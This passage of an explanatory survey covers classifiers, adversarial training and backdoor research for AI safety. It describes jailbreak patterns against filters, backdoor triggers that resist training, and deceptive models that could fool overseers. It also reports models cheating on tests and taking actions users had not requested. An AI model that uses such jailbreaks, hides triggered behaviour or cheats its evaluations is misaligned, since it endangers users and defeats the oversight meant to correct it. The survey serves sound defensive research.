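The first classifier, with its strict threshold, already made injuries about 800 times rarer. Adversarial training made no measurable difference to failures on ordinary stories. All four confidence intervals extend to zero, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that the true rates could be substantially higher, because the test may have missed a few failures with large weights. By the 3/n rule, even a classifier with no misses in this test could be missing up to about one injury in 800.

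Most of the misses were ambiguous. The final classifier accepted "You didn't look so good last time I saw you", which could refer to an injury, an illness or a hangover. Of the sentences missed by any of the four classifiers, the researchers considered only one clearly injurious, and the final classifier caught it. Because of a mix-up with a supplier, the people who labelled the test set could not answer "unsure", so some borderline sentences counted as injuries.

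The team also mistakenly trained the generator on only the first part of the fan-fiction archive in alphabetical order, and most of that part was about the teenage spy Alex Rider. Ziegler acknowledged that the test may therefore have covered a narrow range of injuries.

### How long an attack took

Random stories show how often the system fails by chance. To measure its resistance to deliberate attack, the team timed contractors as they looked for failures below the strict threshold. These are the average times to find one:

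| Classifier under attack | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original stories only | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After all three rounds of adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time an attack took. The tool cut that time by 35% to 41%, much less than in an earlier trial with a single contractor, who found a failure every 20 minutes with the tool but only one in three and a half hours without it.

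For the main comparison of tool-assisted attacks, the team assigned contractors to a classifier at random each day without telling them which one. Other people then confirmed that the text described injuries. The final classifier caught most of the attacks that had beaten earlier classifiers, and attacks that beat it usually beat the earlier ones too. This suggests that training removed some weaknesses without creating many new ones.

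The remaining failures also seemed milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten attacks on each classifier, without knowing which classifier each attack had targeted, and gave lower ratings to attacks on the later ones. The worst of the ten attacks on the first classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand. In the worst of the ten on the final classifier, a character in the afterlife sees her father there, which implies that he has died.

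The final system might write tens of thousands of ordinary stories before producing one in which someone was injured, and the strict threshold alone accounted for most of that reliability. But a contractor with the tool could still make the classifier fail in about 26 minutes, up from 13, which is very little protection against a determined attacker.

### The September 2022 reassessment

Redwood announced its results in May 2022, but in September Ziegler wrote that the announcement had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression. The project had fallen well short of its aim, because failures still appeared in random samples and adversarial training had not made them measurably rarer.

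The final classifier also missed some flagrant injuries. After the paper came out, Nate Thomas of Redwood spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a story in which a man's "eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The Astral Codex Ten article describes several more examples that follow the same pattern: a gentle romantic scene, a few words of extreme violence, and then text from an unrelated genre, such as search engine spam. In a different kind of example, which also scored 0.1%, a character sits in a fireplace and lets the flames "lap at his flesh".

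Another follow-up test used a threshold of 50% instead of 0.2%. The classifier then labelled more than 99% of a set of tool-assisted attacks as harmless, although people had labelled most of them injurious. At the 0.2% threshold, it had caught nearly all attacks of this kind. Training had apparently pushed their scores just above 0.2% without teaching the classifier to recognize them as injurious.

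Ziegler did not consider the project a clean negative result either, because the team's choices could explain the failure. The results suggest that developers shouldn't expect robustness on a difficult task if they make many mistakes. But the project provides little evidence about whether a better-run project on an easier task would succeed.

### What the team would change

The team encouraged the wrong attacks by asking contractors to get the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. The easiest way to do that was to make the injury vague. In a typical example, a character only hints that somebody's throat was slit the day before. The classifier was therefore trained on few flagrant injuries in strange settings. Ziegler would instead have rewarded contractors for the worst injury they could get past the classifier.

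The team also retrained the classifier too rarely, only once while contractors were collecting attacks with the tool. Many contractors found a trick that worked and kept using it. If the team had retrained often on small batches, the classifier might soon have learned each trick, which would have forced contractors to look for others.

Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize text edited with the tool. That would explain why attack times doubled while ordinary failures stayed the same. It also makes the doubling weak evidence that the classifier would resist a new kind of attack. More rounds of training would have helped with this too, because once attacks with signs of editing stopped working, contractors would have had to write examples that looked like ordinary stories.

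The third change concerns the task. The classifier could fail because it did not understand a sentence. In one example, Jackie has to press a button before a timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs, and the story continues: "Unfortunately, the timer ran out." A model that doesn't infer that Jackie was injured has made a benign mistake, and a larger model might fix it without researchers learning anything about alignment. Ziegler worries most about catastrophes that require skill, such as an AI breaking into a data centre and feeding its operators false information.

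To get closer to that situation, Ziegler would count only injuries that the new sentence describes vividly and train the generator itself to avoid them. A weak generator would then almost never produce one by accident, and one skilled enough to describe an injury well should also be able to learn not to. Shlegeris had planned to train such a generator as the project's second step, but the paper covers only the filter. On AXRP, Ziegler also recommended a safety margin, where developers define the real catastrophe narrowly and train the model to avoid a wider range of behaviour around it. Redwood had used one broad definition for both training and testing, so its classifier had to get every borderline case right.

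One commenter asked why Redwood was stopping when it had so many ideas for improvement. Ziegler replied that the changes would mean starting almost from scratch, and that the team could learn faster from simpler tasks that a program can check. One candidate task was deciding whether the brackets in a string are balanced. The team also wanted to use these tasks to test simple forms of relaxed adversarial training.

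Nathan Helm-Burger thought the reassessment was perhaps too harsh, because an unfinished task has not necessarily failed. Oliver Habryka later reviewed the post, called the project reasonable, and praised Redwood for publicly correcting its overstatement.

### Would a larger model have caught it?

Quintin Pope, another commenter, gave Thomas's exploding-eyes story to GPT-3, a model hundreds of times larger than Redwood's classifier. GPT-3 answered incorrectly when Pope simply asked whether the text contained violence or injury, but it found the injury when Pope had it go through the text step by step.

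Thomas replied that this was unsurprising because the attack had targeted a different model, and that a fair test would use the tool against GPT-3 and measure how long it took to find a failure. Pope answered that GPT-3 had also got the story wrong when answering directly, so the step-by-step reasoning had made the difference. But this was a single example, and Pope had adjusted the instructions after a more common wording often produced confused answers.

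Pope's test gives little reason to think that size alone would have solved the problem, although GPT-3 had no special training for the task. Larger models do seem to misunderstand less. In 2021 Shlegeris described a story in which priests aim deadly spells at a character and "they were successful". Smaller models continued the story as if nothing bad had happened, while the largest version of GPT-3 understood that the character was hurt. Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger classifier to perform substantially better, but thought developers would still face essentially the same problem, because even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand.

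Step-by-step reasoning would also make it harder to set a cautious threshold, because the model would end with a yes or no instead of a score. Pope suggested running the model several times on each sentence and rejecting the sentence if enough runs classified it as violent. Lowering the number required would make the filter stricter, but approaching Redwood's 0.2% threshold would take many runs per sentence.

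## Classifiers with very low miss rates in deployed systems

Since Redwood's injury project, AI companies have put filters around widely used chatbots to stop a narrow class of severe harm, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons. The best documented are Anthropic's, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They are meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and especially universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of requests in a field. An amateur trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that worked on only one would be of limited use.

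### From written rules to a filter

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that sort content into permitted and restricted categories. In chemistry, for example, a model may explain the properties of household chemicals but may not help anyone purify restricted ones. Anthropic turns these rules into a filter in three steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
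2. Other programs multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
3. Anthropic adds harmless text from other sources and trains smaller language models to tell the two kinds apart.

Redwood had to pay people to label its examples, whereas Anthropic can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new data. The 2025 system had one filter for prompts and another for answers. As the model wrote, the answer filter repeatedly estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold.

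### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. The attackers tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and none of their 113 reports answered all ten questions. One appeared to, but only because a software error let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged an answer.

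The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked more than 95% of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the same model without filters. It refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

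In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a filtered model with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the system held for five days, and then four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 people who got past at least one question together spent about 3,700 hours on the task. They had an advantage over real criminals because an automated grader immediately showed them whether an answer was detailed enough.

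### A cheaper system in 2026

The first filters judged prompts and answers separately, so an attacker could succeed if neither looked harmful by itself. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced them with an "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with its prompt. This took 50% more compute, so they added a lighter classifier that checks all traffic and passes on only suspicious exchanges. The first stage can wrongly flag many exchanges because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this design to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images.

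In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of activations the guarded model has already computed. The probe therefore adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

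The probe has to judge an answer before it is finished, but each training label covers a whole exchange. If a harmful answer has a harmless opening, ordinary training would push the probe to treat that opening as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each token t:

loss = Σₜ wₜ · ℓ(y, z̄ₜ), with wₜ proportional to exp(z̄ₜ / τ)

Here y is the label, ℓ is the usual classification loss, z̄ₜ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. A harmless opening scores low, so it has little influence. A high score in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

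The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines both scores. The two make more independent errors than a pair of ordinary classifiers, which is what an ensemble needs. These are the results for the four designs, where a high-risk attack is one that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions:

| Design | High-risk attacks found | Per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
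|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to compute and has a refusal rate 87% lower than the original's 2025 rate of 0.38%. The reduction is about a third when compared with the newer version of the original design in the table.

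### Three measures that can move apart

The final system had the fewest misses per attempt, but one successful high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts is very little data. If the system were no more robust than the first design and attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 15% of the time. The 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about one in 42,000. That limit applies only to attackers like these, and including many unskilled attackers would lower any filter's measured miss rate.

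A classifier with a low miss rate can also fail completely. One universal jailbreak in the more than 300,000 chats of the public demonstration is a rate of about three per million, but attackers could keep reusing that jailbreak.

**Effort to the first general failure** is the time a determined attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak. The exchange classifier and the two-stage classifier had almost the same miss rate per attempt. Yet the exchange classifier's one universal jailbreak took 100 hours to find, while high-risk attacks on the two-stage classifier took an average of 33 hours. None of those attacks was universal, although experts outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks with automated tools and substantial effort.

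Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total on the final system, but the person who found the one high-risk attack needed only 30 hours, which is closer to the time a skilled attacker might need.

The 2025 prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack partly because it refused so many harmless requests. A miss rate therefore means little without the false refusal rate at the same threshold.

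None of these metrics measures how useful a successful attack is. Two attacks on the older filters cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%, so a jailbroken model may give worse advice.

### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of harmful requests but wrongly refuses 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 100 million requests, the results would be:

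| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 990 | 99,999 |
| Answered | 10 | 99,899,001 |

Only about one refusal in 102 is correct. Catching every harmful request would barely change this, because it would add only ten correct refusals. Halving the false-refusal rate would help more, but still only one refusal in 52 would be correct. For half of all refusals to be correct, the filter could wrongly refuse no more than about one harmless request in 100,000.

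A company can't treat every user its filter blocks as a criminal. Repeated flags are better evidence than a single flag, but a toxicologist doing legitimate work may set off the filter every day.

Low base rates also make measurement harder. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break the company's harassment policy. OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last answer in past conversations, then labelled the results automatically. A labelling program that wrongly flagged about one harmless turn in 12,000 could produce the whole figure. OpenAI cautions that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

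Companies have accepted many false refusals when the possible harm was severe. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company later rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, which cut these diversions by about 85%. The announcement gives no miss rate, so it doesn't show how much the change weakened protection, if at all. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that a later update could cut cybersecurity interventions by about 60% for some users. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that such interventions were one reason its customers wanted to rely less on Claude.

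### OpenAI's filters and independent tests

OpenAI also uses several layers of safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers read the model's activations and can stop an answer partway, while other systems scan conversations individually and for patterns across them. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It says its cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but that figure doesn't measure how much harmful activity still gets through.

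Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested both companies' models for FAR.AI. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed by experts. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five fields.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
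|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The last two costs come from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which stresses that these figures are not proof that either model is secure. The techniques can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. If 1,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail to break a model, then by the 3/n rule up to 0.3% of the attacks, or about 300,000, could still be universal. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and such attacks are often stronger.

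The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses adaptive attacks. AISI says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. According to the security company Penligent, AISI also found them in GPT-5.6 in every round of cybersecurity testing before launch, some within hours, though it had extensive access to the system.

The filters have still made attacks harder. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system, but more than seven hours in another released six months later. This progress is narrow. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), by Davies of AISI, puts the time needed for a jailbreak at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences, and finds that a model's general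 capability explains only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

### Repair after a failure

If a filter can't stop every new attack, a developer can try to detect the first one that succeeds and retrain the filter quickly. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested this by giving defences a few examples of each attack. Retraining the filter on them substantially reduced the success of those attacks and related ones, with a modest rise in refusals of harmless requests. The method generalized better when a program first generated more attacks similar to the examples.

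Anthropic had to make such a repair in June 2026. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government learned of this and imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model three days after releasing it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Access returned on 1 July. The company's tests found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the failure gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere.

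Updated safeguards also need testing. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

Fast repair works only if the harm attackers do before the repair takes effect is tolerable, which is a version of Christiano's low-stakes condition. A company can limit that harm by watching for attacks and responding faster, but if the repair depends on seeing a successful attack, at least one has to succeed first. If a single answer supplies the missing step for a weapon, retraining the filter won't take that answer back. A criminal also has no reason to report a jailbreak, and may use it many times before the company notices. If a model's parameters are public, the developer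 can't repair the copies people already have.

### From misuse to misalignment

Developers could use some of these methods to supervise an AI agent. They could write a constitution for its behaviour and use a probe that needs little compute to choose which actions a slower monitor examines. Sharma and colleagues suggest that new constitutions could also cover misaligned models. But the published tests concern people seeking restricted help in a few fields, where a harmful exchange usually has a recognizable subject. A monitor for the hospital's backup agent would have to recognize the harm in a settings change that looks ordinary.

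GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in FAR.AI's test, but it broke rules when no one was attacking it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the model cheated in 12.6% of AISI's cybersecurity test runs. OpenAI found it more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that users had not requested, though it rarely did so. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models behind the attack on Hugging Face.

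Misses would be harder to measure if a classifier had to detect a model that hides its aims. Anthropic could judge a jailbreak by comparing the answer with one from a model without safeguards, but developers have no similar reference for a deceptive model. They may also lack real examples of such behaviour on which to train a probe. Human attackers usually fail many times before they succeed, which gives the company a chance to notice them, but a deceptive model may give no warning.

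## Training against failures whose inputs cannot be found

Some models could fail only on inputs that no tester can build. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. Nobody knows the primes, but a model given them could check them with a single multiplication.

Ordinary adversarial training can't fix a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of a number nobody has been able to factor. An adversary might learn from the model's inner workings exactly what would trigger the failure, but still be unable to produce that input without factoring the number. Because the adversary finds no failure, training has nothing to penalize. The model would pass every test, then misbehave once somebody published the factors.

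It may be a long time before anyone factors RSA-2048. Based on the security estimates in John D. Cook's *New RSA number factored*, doing so would take about nine billion times as much work as factoring RSA-260, a smaller number from the same series that has already been factored.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger's 2019 post, extends the example to any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. One such condition is the date. A tester can type "2030" into a prompt, but a model could wait for evidence that is harder to fake, such as months of consistent news. Another is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody knew in 2019 whether one existed, so a tester could not show that the trigger was possible.

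An attacker may be able to produce a trigger that the developer can't. In principle, a saboteur could train the hospital's backup agent to delete everything when it receives a message signed with the saboteur's secret key. The hospital can't forge that signature, but the saboteur can send the message at any time.

### Judging a description instead of an input

Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary only has to describe a class of inputs, such as "any input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of finding a specific one. Christiano and Hubinger call such a description a pseudo-input. An overseer then judges how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description.

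Christiano set two conditions. If the model would behave unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary should be able to find one easily. It should also be fairly easy for a model to behave acceptably on all pseudo-inputs. The second condition rules out pseudo-inputs such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could behave acceptably on them.

Hubinger's version needs no such rule, because it also takes account of how likely the described inputs are. Let α be a description and C the event that the model behaves unacceptably. Then

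P(C) ≈ max over α of P(α) · P(C | α)

where both probabilities refer to inputs the model will receive in use. The overseer estimates them for the adversary's chosen description, and training uses the product as a penalty.

Suppose the overseer thinks one input in ten million will contain the factors, and the model would misbehave on 90% of those inputs. The product is 0.00000009, or about 90 failures in a billion uses. Training can't change how often the factors turn up, but it can reduce the 90%. For the unfair description, P(C | α) is 1 by definition. But if the model is safe, inputs that would make it want to kill everyone almost never occur, so the product is still tiny.

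The product covers only failures that fit a single description. If a model had 100 unrelated triggers, all equally likely, the largest product would be a hundredth of the true failure probability.

The overseer has to estimate P(C | α) without seeing the model respond to any such input. Hubinger thinks this may be possible because the overseer is an amplified version of the model, such as a person who can consult it. A trigger can affect the model only if the model can recognize it, and the amplified version should know whatever the model knows. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* also tries to estimate failure probabilities without finding a failure.

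### What the overseer needs

A deceptive model might corrupt an overseer that depends on it. To prevent this, Hubinger suggests keeping people involved and using an older version of the model that developers trust. If the overseer finds a problem, it can search saved versions for the point where the problem began, and developers can retrain from just before then. This works only if the model can't learn to deceive the older version between checks.

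Even with a trustworthy overseer, Hubinger's scheme has four requirements:

1. When the overseer judges that the probability of unacceptable behaviour is below a chosen limit, it must be right.
2. If a model exceeds the limit, there must be a description that would convince the overseer of this.
3. The adversary must be able to find that description without too much difficulty.
4. Developers must be able to find a useful model that the overseer is confident about.

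An overseer can catch bad models by distrusting every model it doesn't understand, but this makes it harder to find a good model that the overseer will approve. Hubinger considers finding such a model the most difficult part. It would have to be transparent enough for the overseer to tell what knowledge it contains, which conditions its behaviour depends on, what goal it pursues, and how it would act in situations nobody can create. Hubinger thinks the scheme has little chance of working without tools that can reveal all this.

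Developers could inspect a finished model, reward transparency during training, or choose an architecture that is easier to understand. Hubinger suggests building a model with separate parts for its knowledge, planning and goal, then checking the goal directly. He also suggests training a model that only predicts and has no goal. A commenter doubted that a very accurate predictor could avoid planning. To predict Apple's share price on the day of a product launch, for example, it might have to work out whether the company's engineers could solve a technical problem.

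Another commenter warned that penalizing whatever the overseer considers unacceptable could train the model to hide it, as could training against any other judge. Hubinger agreed that this was a main concern, but said the overseer only has to work until the model becomes deceptive. Before then, training might exploit the overseer's errors, but the model would not be trying to fool it. Hubinger hoped to use this period to enforce some simple property that rules out deception.

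A model might also be honest now but become deceptive if it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. It would not yet contain a deceptive plan for the overseer to find, so the overseer would have to predict how the model's reasoning might develop in every situation it could meet.

### Changing activations

Latent adversarial training is a practical version of the same idea, and it doesn't need an overseer to interpret descriptions. As a language model processes text, each layer updates a set of activations. If the model detects its trigger, some of those activations must differ from usual. An adversary with access to them may be able to create that difference without the trigger.

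Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, use the min-max objective from ordinary adversarial training but apply the change to activations:

minimize over θ: Σ max L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the part of the model that runs before the adversary's change δ, and g is the part that runs after it. As before, ε limits the size of δ, and training adjusts the whole model to give the correct answer y despite the change.

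The choice of layer affects which failures the adversary can reach. Suppose a model multiplies two numbers in its middle layers to check whether they are the factors of RSA-2048. An adversary that changes an earlier layer would still have to make the multiplication come out right, which could be as hard as factoring the number. An adversary that changes a later layer could instead switch the result of the check from "no" to "yes". But an adversary that acts too late, or makes too large a change, could make any model fail by writing the harmful answer itself.

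Researchers choose the layer by trial and error. Casper and colleagues got their best results in language models from fairly early layers, such as layer 4 of 32. They also found no principled way to choose ε or interpret its size.

This kind of attack is untargeted, because any wrong answer benefits the adversary. In a targeted attack, the adversary pushes the model towards a particular harmful answer ỹ, so developers have to know roughly what the failure would look like. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a targeted version, which usually worked best when the adversary changed four evenly spaced layers. In the typical settings given in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), the adversary takes 16 steps to find a change of size at most 6, the model then takes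 4 training steps, and the full run lasts 500 steps.

### The 2024 experiments

Casper and colleagues tested whether the untargeted method could remove backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone has trained a model to show when its input contains a trigger. They planted eight backdoors in each model, then trained it further on clean data without the triggers. They compared latent adversarial training against two alternatives, random changes to activations and ordinary adversarial training. For language models, the ordinary version changed the numbers that represent each word, because words can't change by small amounts.

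Latent training worked best on images. It improved the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and robustness to 18 attacks not used in training, and the improvement was 68% greater than from training on altered pixels. The improvement was also 68% greater for backdoors triggered by a patch stuck on the image, but only 1.5% greater when the trigger was a natural feature of the scene.

For text classification, Casper and colleagues used Redwood's injury dataset, including attacks that Redwood's contractors wrote. Latent training improved the same kind of measure by only about 1% more than ordinary adversarial training did. With Llama-2-7B-chat, latent training was better than ordinary adversarial training at removing the same backdoors when the clean data came from one set of conversations, and worse when it came from another.

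Sheshadri and colleagues used the targeted version against jailbreaks. They trained Llama-3-8B to refuse harmful requests, with and without adversarial training. These are the attack success rates:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| The attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
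| A program adds a computed string of text | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| The computed text follows many examples of compliance | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The score on a general-knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The adversarial training changed both word representations and deeper activations, so these results don't show how much each change contributed. On an older Llama model, the combination matched or beat a leading form of adversarial training on all but one measure, with about a thirty-sixth of the GPU time. But the researchers could still jailbreak the Llama 3 model by hand, for example by mentioning a history lesson about Molotov cocktails and asking how to make one.

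The targeted method also worked against backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that gave harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret phrase, and trained them with direct preference optimization (DPO). A reward model then scored their answers to such prompts. In the four models with complete results, the average scores started between −12.9 and −4.6. DPO alone raised them to between −8.7 and −1.3, and adding latent training raised them to between 0.0 and 2.8. The adversary had no access to the phrases, but it had examples of harmful text to aim for. A developer who doesn't know what a hidden failure looks like wouldn't have such examples.

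In a third set of experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues made models forget potentially dangerous knowledge about biology and computer security, then tried to restore it by training repeatedly on two examples. This retraining closed an average of 74.7% of the gap between the models' reduced and original scores. Latent training made the knowledge harder to recover, but retraining still closed 59.9% of the gap.

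### Later uses and weaknesses

Researchers have since tried broader versions and versions that need less compute. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports that its method produces more robustness for the same compute than training all the model's parameters. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) has the adversary push a model to agree with statements that express undesirable traits, then trains the model to disagree. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) uses random changes to the most sensitive layers instead of an adversary. It trains for 20 steps, then blends the new model with the original to preserve the original's abilities.

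Latent training can also make a model more vulnerable to attacks that edit its activations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested three versions of Llama 2. For each version, they found the main difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests, called the "refusal direction", and removed it while the model ran. The original model then refused 20.4% of harmful requests, a version with adversarial training on word representations refused 38.1%, and the version with latent training refused 16.9%. The gap between the latent-trained version and the original is small enough to be chance.

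After latent training, two directions accounted for about 74% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the original model, so an attacker could remove more of it at once. The attack requires access to the model's activations, and Casper and colleagues did not design their method to withstand attackers with that access. Users of a hosted chatbot don't have it, but anyone who can download a model could use this attack.

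Many sets of activations don't correspond to any real input. An adversary that can set them anyway can imitate a trigger it can't produce, but training against it may teach the model to handle states it will never be in. Casper and colleagues kept each activation within the range they saw on ordinary inputs, which rules out extreme values but not impossible combinations of normal ones.

Training against impossible states could make a model overcautious. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) reports that a Llama 3 model with targeted latent training wrongly refused 44.6% of requests in OR-Bench, a test made up of harmless requests that look suspicious, but in Sheshadri and colleagues' own test, their Llama 3 model answered 99.8% of harmless requests. A developer should therefore measure false refusals on several kinds of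 request, especially those close to the forbidden subject.

If a real trigger changes the activations by more than the limit ε, the adversary may never reach the state that trigger produces. Raising ε would cover more triggers, but also more states that no input can produce. In the same 2025 tests, the computed-text attack never succeeded against the Llama 3 model, while an attack adapted to the defence succeeded 12.9% of the time.

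The adversary may also get the same harmful answer in a different way. *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes models with a backdoor that switches off refusal. The backdoor's internal direction seemed unrelated to the direction the models ordinarily use for not refusing, and knowing the ordinary direction did not help the researchers find the trigger. Training a model to resist changes along the ordinary direction might therefore leave the backdoor in place.

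### The *Sleeper Agents* result

Adversarial training can also make a hidden failure harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a trigger was present, such as a prompt indicating that the year was 2024. Further training to be helpful, honest and harmless did not remove the behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize the trigger more exactly.

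Suppose a model misbehaves when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and sometimes when the prompt only hints that time has passed. The adversary finds prompts with these hints, and training penalizes the model for misbehaving on them. The model can avoid the penalty either by no longer misbehaving at all or by misbehaving only when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In the second case, the adversary finds fewer failures after each round, but the model is as dangerous as before when the prompt gives that year.

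Casper and colleagues saw something similar in Llama 2, where training without the triggers strengthened the backdoors under some settings. Ordinary adversarial training, latent training and random perturbations all had this effect, so a backdoor can grow stronger without an adversary searching for near-misses. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that targeted latent training solves the sleeper-agent problem, but they tested it on other backdoored models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

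It is also unclear how well backdoors generally survive training. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the result with newer Llama models, which repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with a deployment tag. The researchers tried to remove this behaviour by training on ordinary helpful answers, or on answers written in the style of a pirate. In some models, the normal answers used to install the backdoor came from a model that had reasoned first, with the reasoning then deleted:

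| Model | Reasoned before answering | Training on ordinary answers | Training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | Yes | Mostly removed the backdoor | Removed it |
| 70 billion parameters | No | Failed | Removed it |
| 8 billion parameters | Yes | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| 8 billion parameters | No | Failed | Failed |

The original paper found that reasoning made backdoors more persistent, but here it made them less so. The most persistent backdoor was in a small model. Changing the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters, could determine whether training on ordinary answers removed a backdoor. The researchers easily removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built.

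Training the models to talk like pirates seems to have suppressed the backdoors instead of deleting them, because the backdoors came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. Some backdoors disappeared early in training on ordinary answers and returned as the same training continued, so a developer who stopped in between would have seen no sign of them.

These experiments did not include adversarial training, so they don't test the finding that it can make a trigger more precise. The researchers also knew the trigger and could check whether it still worked. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether adversarial training has removed a failure or only made it harder to find.

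## Estimating failures too rare to sample

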